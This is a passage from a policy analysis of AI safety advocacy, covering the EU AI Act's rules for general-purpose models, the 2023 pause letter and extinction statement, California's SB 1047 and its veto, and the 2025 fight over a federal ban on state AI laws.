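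By October the negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models". Google (2023) replied that any extra tier should depend on tests of what a model can do rather than on compute, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. This was a reasonable technical point, because compute is a poor measure of capability when training methods improve. But Google's solution would have left much of the decision to the companies.

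The most serious opposition came from governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Euractiv (2023) reported that developers would follow codes of conduct and publish technical information about their models, with no sanctions at first. In the Council, four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block a law. These three represented nearly half, so they needed one more government to block the Act.

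France had therefore come to oppose the kind of rule it had proposed eighteen months earlier. Mistral AI, a Paris company that hoped to compete with OpenAI, had been founded in the meantime. It had only eighteen employees, but it had raised €105 million within weeks. Its adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister who, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), had influence with President Macron. Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. These companies achieved more in a few months than the American firms had managed alone, because they had access to governments and gave them a national interest to defend.

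The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the proposal. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Zenner as saying he would have put the chance of success that day at "maybe 0% or 10%". The two sides still reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them, though the rules are lighter for many open-source models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. At the time, this probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, developers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

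The safety groups won binding duties on the model itself, which industry had opposed since 2022. They did not win the high-risk label or compulsory checks by outside assessors, a subject of FLI's recommendations for the trilogues. The compute threshold resembles The Future Society's proposal, but no record shows that the negotiators took it from there. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a compute threshold, so the idea was circulating widely.

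Without these groups, the EU would probably still have regulated large models, given the release of ChatGPT and the interest of Benifei and Tudorache. But the rules might have covered only labelling AI-generated text and disclosing copyrighted training data, which others supported. The groups' clearest contribution was getting general-purpose AI into the draft before ChatGPT appeared, so the Parliament could strengthen an existing clause instead of starting a new debate late in the process.

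### The pause letter and the extinction statement

While the Parliament was revising the bill, two organisations tried to change how the public and governments saw the problem. In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total later passed 30,000. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

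The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easier to sign than FLI's letter because it proposed no policy, whereas the letter had asked for one that these companies opposed. CAIS acted purely as a problem broker, in Knaggård's terms, and left governments to decide what to do.

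#### Did they change the agenda?

Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023, before either text appeared. In the best-known hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. He later reminded Altman of his old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. ChatGPT had drawn Congress's attention to AI, but Blumenthal had barely taken in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

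The subcommittee's next steps were closer to the safety groups' concerns. On 25 July it heard from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all of whom had signed the CAIS statement. In September Blumenthal and his Republican counterpart, Josh Hawley, proposed licensing for developers of advanced models. The timing is consistent with the letters having had an effect, though Altman had also recommended licensing in May.

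The evidence is more direct in Europe, where politicians named the texts they were answering or quoting. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist claims, promised rules for foundation models and called for an international summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the CAIS sentence in her annual address. But Benifei and Tudorache had proposed their rules before the pause letter came out, so the letter cannot have prompted them.

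The CAIS statement's influence is harder to judge in Britain, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was already interested in AI safety before it appeared, though it may have strengthened his interest. His government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. CAIS published its statement six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there that recognised a potential for catastrophic harm.

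ChatGPT was the main reason legislatures took up AI in 2023. They would have held hearings without the open letters, but would probably have spent more time on jobs, elections and copyright. The letters seem to have changed which risks officials discussed and whom they invited to explain them. It is hard to be more certain because ChatGPT and the warnings both spread around the world within days, so there is no country that had ChatGPT but not the warnings to use as a comparison.

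### Expert status as a substitute for money

CAIS's statement took few resources to produce, and most of its force came from its signatories. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) had already explained why such people might have influence. He studied campaigns by AI researchers from 2013 to 2019, including open letters coordinated by FLI and Google employees' protest against a military contract, which Google then declined to renew.

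Belfield treated the researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy aim. Earlier research had found that such networks persuade governments more easily under these conditions:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
- The issue involves technical systems and good data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions.
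- They seek to influence an early or technical stage of policymaking.
- They are credible and more united than their opponents.

Researchers also had power over their employers because skilled people were scarce and could leave. Most of the conditions Belfield lists cost little, although he did not compare expertise with money. A company also cannot easily buy the credibility of someone who appears to speak against their own interest. Hinton drew wide attention in May 2023 partly because he had just left Google and could speak freely.

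Expertise alone had achieved much less before ChatGPT. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's expert group on AI in 2018 and 2019, proposed limits on AI that people could no longer understand or control. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that others in the process did not take him seriously. Few politicians yet saw a problem, so the first of Belfield's conditions was not met.

Belfield also expected the experts' advantage to shrink as the subject became familiar and political, and he doubted they would stay united. They divided almost at once. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and another Turing Award winner, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Legislators who wanted to wait could now cite an expert as distinguished as those who wanted action.

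### Whether the warnings distracted from present harms or helped the companies

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers who also wanted regulation. Days after it appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, objected that it dwelt on imagined future systems and neglected exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms" because it gave executives access to leaders and let them offer voluntary commitments for a distant future. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also warned that powerful actors amplify such narratives, and urged Europe to focus on tangible risks.

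The lobbying over the AI Act is evidence against the claim that the safety groups served the companies. Google and Microsoft spent 2022 and 2023 trying to weaken or remove the duties that FLI wanted. Altman signed the CAIS statement, but in the same month he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. A company could gain from a general warning while opposing a specific law. The claim is therefore a fair criticism of the CAIS statement, which required nothing of its signatories, but it applies less well to FLI's campaign in Brussels.

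The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is hard to support in the EU, where FLI, EDRi and the AI Now Institute all wanted duties on general-purpose models. Groups concerned with discrimination did lose ground in the trilogues, when negotiators let companies judge whether some systems were high-risk, but Corporate Europe Observatory attributes that loss to industry lobbying. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people and found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about present harms.

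The critics have a better case about the Bletchley summit's schedule than about public opinion. More than a hundred organisations complained to Sunak that the summit marginalised the workers and communities that AI already affected. Places were limited and the summit lasted two days, and the organisers gave most of the places and time to governments, companies and researchers concerned with the most advanced models.

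### New groups in Washington

The attention of 2023 also produced organisations intended to last longer than a letter. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several that had started within months:

| Group | What it set out to do in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Become a major influence on AI policy; an entrepreneur, Eric Gastfriend, co-founded it and paid for it himself |
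| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Publish research on reducing risks from the most advanced systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Use polls and briefings to win support for limits on catastrophic risk |
| Center for AI Safety | Add federal lobbying to its research; it registered its first lobbyist that autumn |

Matsakis called these groups "well-monied" and linked most of them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with very rich supporters. The groups had little history in Congress and few staff compared with the technology companies, but the movement's money makes it doubtful that all of them lacked resources.

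The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers by October, about two months after it launched. News outlets such as Axios and Vox reported its polls. In its first poll, 72% of about 1,000 voters surveyed by YouGov preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Advocates can use polls like this to show legislators that voters would not punish action on a risk, in addition to explaining in briefings why the risk is serious.

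Such polls need careful reading because the sponsor chooses the questions, often on subjects that respondents have seldom considered. They also measure people's opinions, not how much the issue matters to them as voters. A voter may want slower development but never choose a candidate because of it, and Congress can safely ignore such a preference.

By early 2024 the companies had organised as well. POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By then Congress had held many hearings but passed no law to limit the risks of advanced models. Representative Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had said he was "freaked out" by such systems, was no longer convinced by the case for a crackdown. He wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before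 he would legislate.

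## 2024: California's SB 1047 passes and is vetoed

While Congress held hearings, advocates found a quicker route in California. Several leading AI companies had their headquarters there, so a state law could reach them without federal action. Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers. The main attempt was Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), introduced by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they proposed or formally backed it. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

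### How a state senator took up AI risk

Wiener was best known for housing bills, though he had also written the state's 2018 net neutrality law. In 2023 he went to a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, quotes a *New York Times* report on the salons and adds that someone asked an acquaintance of the blog's author to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and a few months later she heard that Wiener had been thinking hard about how to help. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it is more reliable about what they did than about their opponents' motives.

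In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists help legislators who already share their goals. Wiener was interested in technology law, but his concern about catastrophic risk seems to have followed these conversations. At this stage people were persuading him, and the help with drafting came later.

In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published a framework, SB 294. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, called it an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do but cannot advance at that point in the year. Lawmakers use such bills to collect comments before they write the full text. The framework already had most of SB 1047's main parts. Developers of the most advanced models would disclose how they tested for dangers and what they would do if they found any, and they would be liable for foreseeable harm.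 Large cloud companies would have to check who their customers were.

Wiener's office named one organisation it had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, said clear company policies on early warning signs could remove most of the risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. The intent bill let Wiener publicly do some of what Kingdon called "softening up" more than six months before a committee first heard the full bill.

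### What the first version required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and to models likely to perform as well as those. His office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, said that such a model would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any existing system.

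Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), set out the duties for a hearing on 2 April. Before training a model, its developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities". A model had such a capability if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
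- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A developer that could rule these out would certify that it had done so, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Other developers could still train their models in most cases, but they would have to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down completely and follow a written safety plan. They would then have to test each finished model and could not release it while an unreasonable risk of severe harm remained. They would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

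The state's attorney general could sue over violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employees who reported violations, made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and small firms.

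### What the three sponsors supplied

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS, made much of the case that the danger was real. Astral Codex Ten presumes that the group also supplied technical expertise, and credits the bill's three sponsors with many of its specifics. No public draft shows which clauses each sponsor wrote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction, endorsed the bill the day Wiener announced it.

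The statement proved useful in committee. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had written that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff responded by quoting the statement. They also pointed out that the companies had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023, and that Sam Altman had told Congress such safeguards were vital. The statement was a single sentence that required nothing of its signatories, but it made it harder for the industry to call the risk imaginary. This is one of the clearer cases of a problem broker's work influencing a later bill.

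Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by teenagers, brought young activists and performers into the coalition supporting the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, credited the group with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He added that some of them dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe and backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. This made the coalition less united than it looked.

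The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group concerned with economic power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that smaller firms needed, and it supported a rule in the bill's early versions that barred these suppliers from price discrimination. Its main cause was CalCompute, as its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), shows. Even Chamber of Progress praised that part of the bill. CalCompute gave legislators with no interest in catastrophic risk a reason to vote for the bill.

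The list of supporters grew substantially over the year. In April it had 41 organisations, including the sponsors. Many were AI safety research groups, student societies or small technology firms, and the only union group was a council of ironworkers. By the day of the veto, the sponsors could also name the state labour federation, the service employees' and food workers' unions, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also cited over 70 academics, more than 180 artists and 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September.

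The most unusual allies were employees of the AI companies themselves. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some were contradicting their own employers, which made them hard to dismiss as uninformed or self-interested. But both chambers had already voted, so the letter could influence only the governor.

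Wiener introduced the bill, accepted amendments and asked colleagues for their votes, none of which the sponsors could do. He also decided what to give up. In the multiple streams framework, he was the political entrepreneur and the sponsors were the policy entrepreneurs.

### Amendments and votes

The bill met little resistance at first. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, and two Assembly committees approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's central duties the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry.

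On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, an influential Assembly member, that it could support the bill if the state punished companies for causing catastrophes and did less to enforce rules before any harm occurred. On 15 August, Wiener announced his largest set of amendments, which he said took the company's concerns into account. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes the amendments, and *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, summarises the version the Legislature passed.

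| Subject | Text before the April hearing | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | A computing threshold and over $100 million in training cost; also modified versions that cost over $10 million to make |
| Developer's duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harm |
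| False certification | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a nine-member board to oversee standards |
| Shutdown | Any covered model without a safety certificate | Only models the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year, from 2026 |

"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in negligence law. A developer meets it by doing what a sensible developer would do, even if something goes wrong. An intermediate draft had required "reasonable assurance", which sounded more like a promise about the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the final version mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

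One change, an annual audit requirement in the final text, made the bill stricter. In the spring, FLI had told the Senate committee that companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for independent audits or a state office with the power to carry them out. Committee staff repeated the suggestion in their analysis. Because FLI's request came first and is on record, this is better evidence of influence on a bill's content than anything in the EU case, although legislators might have thought of audits without it. Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, had once worked for the Assembly's privacy committee, so the group knew how the legislature worked.

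The August amendments satisfied few of the critics. Consumer Watchdog wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that changes suggested by Anthropic had somewhat weakened the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said the amendments were more about optics than substance and did little for universities or open-source developers. But Anthropic moved to cautious support, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also praised the bill.

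The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office. Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call, so early reports gave a lower count. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), first gave it as 41 to 9, the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat chamber. ABC News, in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, accordingly reported that the bill had "squeaked by". The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 9.

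Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become weaker in most respects. Wiener had made concessions to reduce resistance, but national publicity and a larger lobbying campaign increased it over the same months, as the research on salience would predict.

### The case against the bill

Liability was the most serious objection. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce compared AI developers to an engine maker that had to guarantee nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around its product. A developer might likewise be held liable if a stranger retrained its model on weapons data years after release.

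CalChamber overstated the bill's requirements when it wrote of guarantees and of liability "regardless of culpability", because the final bill required reasonable care. But its concern about other people's modifications was sound, because the bill transferred responsibility to whoever modified a model only if the modification cost more than $10 million. A malicious user would probably spend far less, and the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent the harm. Supporters wanted this because the developer is the only party the state can expect to obey the law. A court would have had to decide how much care was enough, with no case law to guide it.

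That uncertainty mattered most for open models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and change. Once a model is published, its developer can't block a dangerous user or withdraw it, as a company running a model on its own servers can. The only sure way to show reasonable care might have been not to publish. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known figures in AI, also argued that people would hesitate to build on models that someone else might have to switch off. The amendment that limited the shutdown rule to models a developer controls addressed her point fairly well, but it did not remove the liability.

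*California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, an article in an investment firm's publication, Air Street Press, criticised the early definition of a covered model because a clause about "similar performance" could have brought in much cheaper models as training methods improved. It also objected that developers would have to prove a negative, namely that a model could not make certain harms easier. Wiener's amendments later at least partly addressed both complaints by adding the $100 million threshold and dropping the advance certificate of safety.

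Critics also said that a narrow circle had shaped the bill. Many of its first listed supporters came from AI safety research, which lends the criticism some weight. Wald thought the August changes had appeased a couple of leading companies and ignored everyone else. But Wiener had published the framework in September 2023 and asked for comments, and the industry associations had seen the bill in time to put their objections to the Senate committee by April. A more reasonable complaint is that university researchers and open-source developers had no trade association in Sacramento, so few of them spoke up until the bill was well advanced.

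Opponents also argued that the matter belonged to Congress. OpenAI said that weapons and national security were federal subjects, and the trade associations warned of inconsistent state laws. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own, but by then Congress had spent more than a year on the subject without passing one.

### How the two lobbies compared

California's lobbying reports are not detailed enough to calculate or compare what each side spent on SB 1047. They list the bills an organisation worked on but do not divide its spending among them, and a company like Google lobbied on many bills that year.

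In April, 41 organisations supported the bill and nine opposed it, but these counts alone are misleading because all nine opponents were associations, such as CalChamber and TechNet, that spoke for large memberships. Transformer, in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or belonged to groups that were, though it noted that a company does not necessarily share every position of its trade group. KQED reported in *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring.

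The technology companies nevertheless started slowly. While the bill was pending, Air Street Press complained that its fellow opponents were arguing on X, where few legislators would notice, but the safety groups were producing research, briefings and ready proposals. "One side has just not shown up to the fight," it wrote. It advised opponents to stop attacking the advocates' motives, find founders the bill would hurt and offer an alternative.

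The opponents did organise over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz ran a loud public campaign, and Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters. Local News Matters, in *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), noted that the companies wrote little in these letters about whistleblower protections and that opponents concentrated on the cost of compliance for startups. Klein told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies, and that the resulting campaign hid broad public support for regulation.

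### The disputed polls

That claim of public support depended on polls whose wording each side attacked. Opponents published a poll that, according to Astral Codex Ten, described the bill as a threat to innovation that would create a vast bureaucracy. The blog's paraphrase is a caricature, but its complaint is reasonable, since few respondents would have known much about SB 1047. The sponsors said "77% of California voters" supported the bill without saying which poll they meant or how it had described the bill.

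People from both sides then agreed on a neutrally worded poll question. When asked it, 62% of Californians supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. This is the best figure available because both sides accepted the question before they knew the result. The bill was popular, although the sponsors' preferred figure for support was fifteen points higher.

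Like the 2023 polls, this one did not show how many people cared enough about the issue to base their vote on it. Four thousand calls in a month was a respectable effort for small groups, but California has about 39 million people. Newsom could reasonably conclude that a veto would lose him few votes.

### Testing the explanations for the veto

Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. He said any solution had to rest on empirical evidence about how AI was developing.

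These weaknesses in a compute threshold are real, but they probably don't explain the veto by themselves. The bill had singled out large models from the beginning, and *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* quotes Wiener as saying that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time for changes. In August a spokesperson for Newsom had said that the office does not typically comment on pending bills, so its public silence proves little. But if Newsom wanted a different bill, he could still have negotiated in private, and Wiener's reply implies that he did not negotiate.

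Astral Codex Ten goes further and claims that nobody wanted the bill to regulate small models, which is close to true. CalChamber did complain in the months after the veto that the threshold left cheaper dangerous models unchecked, but it didn't want the state to regulate models at all.

The evidence for industry influence is stronger, though indirect. In May, three months before the Legislature finished its work, Newsom told an AI conference in Berkeley that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated. He began the reasoning in his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also demanded that the law consider how people use a system, as Google and Microsoft had argued in Brussels and CalChamber had argued in Sacramento. According to the blog, Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had given $200,000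 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. That donation does not show why Newsom vetoed the bill three years later, but he would not have mentioned it in his veto message even if it had influenced him.

Newsom accepted only part of the industry's case, however. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role where national security was concerned. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, including some that technology companies disliked. The most plausible reading is that he worried about losing investment and needed no lobbyist to suggest it. If so, lobbying reinforced his opinion more than it changed it.

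Federal Democrats probably made the veto easier. On 15 August eight of California's House members, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful". Lofgren had objected that the rules were premature, relied on an underdeveloped science and focused on hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones. Newsom used much the same language when he asked for "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". Other critics had used it too, so he may not have taken it from her. But he had spoken of over-regulation months before the letter, which suggests that the Democrats gave him political cover for a decision he was already inclined to make. Pelosi's opposition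 to the bill made it harder to accuse him of siding with technology companies against his own party.

The House members and Pelosi cited Li's article against the bill, and on the day of the veto Newsom named her first among the experts who would advise him on new rules. Opponents of SB 1047 relied on her standing much as supporters had relied on that of Hinton and Bengio. Critics pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company. The bill's opponents had raised similar questions about the motives of Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, and he had given up about $20 million of equity in an AI company to end the suspicion.

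### A majority without a disaster

SB 1047 went further than the standard account of focusing events would predict. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, and the models the bill covered did not yet exist when Wiener introduced it. ChatGPT had put AI on legislatures' agendas, and California lawmakers were considering roughly 50 AI bills that session. Most dealt with harms people could already see, such as deepfakes or discrimination. Wiener and the people who had talked to him were a large part of the reason that one of the bills concerned mass casualties and that it won majorities in both chambers.

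Without the three groups, Wiener would probably still have introduced some AI bill, given his district and his habit of taking up new subjects. He would have been much less likely to win the support of unions, actors and two Turing Award winners, or to keep a majority in the Assembly after the House Democrats came out against him. The sponsors substantially influenced the agenda and the bill's content, and they probably helped it pass the Legislature.

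The bill's supporters had far less influence over the governor. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but was five short in the Assembly. An override was even less likely than that count suggests, because the Legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years and members of a governor's own party rarely want to try. Opponents therefore needed to persuade only Newsom. He also had no televised disaster to contend with, whereas President Bush, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, would have had to explain a veto to people who had seen the oil on television.

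In his veto message, Newsom committed himself to more than his critics acknowledged. He told the Senate, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," and added that California must adopt safety protocols, with enforceable consequences for bad actors. Advocates could quote those sentences to him the following year, when Wiener returned with a narrower bill.

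## 2025: the defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2024, while the California Legislature was considering SB 1047, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. AI safety groups campaigned against the ban alongside state officials, unions, churches and some of Trump's best-known supporters. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

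### How the ban got into a budget bill

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a federal ban to Thierer and suggests that SB 1047 inspired much of the push for it. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state rules. OpenAI wanted a voluntary national framework instead, and Google wanted unified rules for the most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, acknowledged that states needed some assurance of federal action. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he said in February.

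On 11 May Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released text for the House bill that barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The ban also covered AI systems and automated decision systems. The committee approved the text three days later by 29 to 24. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, after adding an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

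This time the policy window favored the companies' side. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, Thierer had a proposal ready, and the White House wanted the bill finished by 4 July. It was also a "reconciliation" bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

Including the ban in this bill made the ban harder to defeat. Its opponents could normally have blocked a new measure by denying its supporters a majority, but they now had to either win a majority for removing the ban or defeat the president's most important bill.

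### The case for one national rule

A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's requirements can affect how it builds the model for everyone. Supporters of the ban argued that Congress, which has power over interstate commerce, should set such rules. They also pointed to the number of state proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. A large company can pay lawyers to follow them all, but a startup may struggle to do so.

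Opponents replied that the state laws rarely conflict. When Obsolete asked for laws that no company could obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. A company can obey laws that define AI differently, but checking its product against each definition costs money. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is less persuasive, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, calculated on the association's own assumptions.

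The industry's argument supports a national law better than it supports banning state laws without replacing them. When Congress overrode state rules on food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, it replaced them with federal ones. Supporters of the ban said a pause would give Congress time to write federal AI rules, but companies that no longer faced state rules would have had less reason to accept federal ones. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Congress could override state laws later if they caused trouble.

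### Rewriting the ban to fit the Senate's rules

The Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken the rule, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), states would have to comply with the ban to receive funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband programme. The bill would add $500 million to that programme.

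Many people in Washington expected the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, to reject the ban, but she cleared it on 21 June. Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute who had been a senior Senate aide for two decades, told Obsolete that he was "shocked". He and others had not expected to be fighting the ban so soon.

Cruz's solution led to a dispute over how much money a state would lose by regulating AI. He said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, wrote on 26 June that the condition would most likely apply to the entire $42.45 billion. MacDonough reopened her review that week, though LawAI's memo suggests she may already have noticed the problem. She then allowed the provision as long as the condition applied only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate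 parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | A direct ban on enforcing AI laws | Laws with criminal penalties, among others |
| Senate, cleared 21 June | 10 years | A condition on broadband funds, with the amount in dispute | "Generally applicable" laws |
| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | A condition on broadband funds | Child-safety and likeness laws, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

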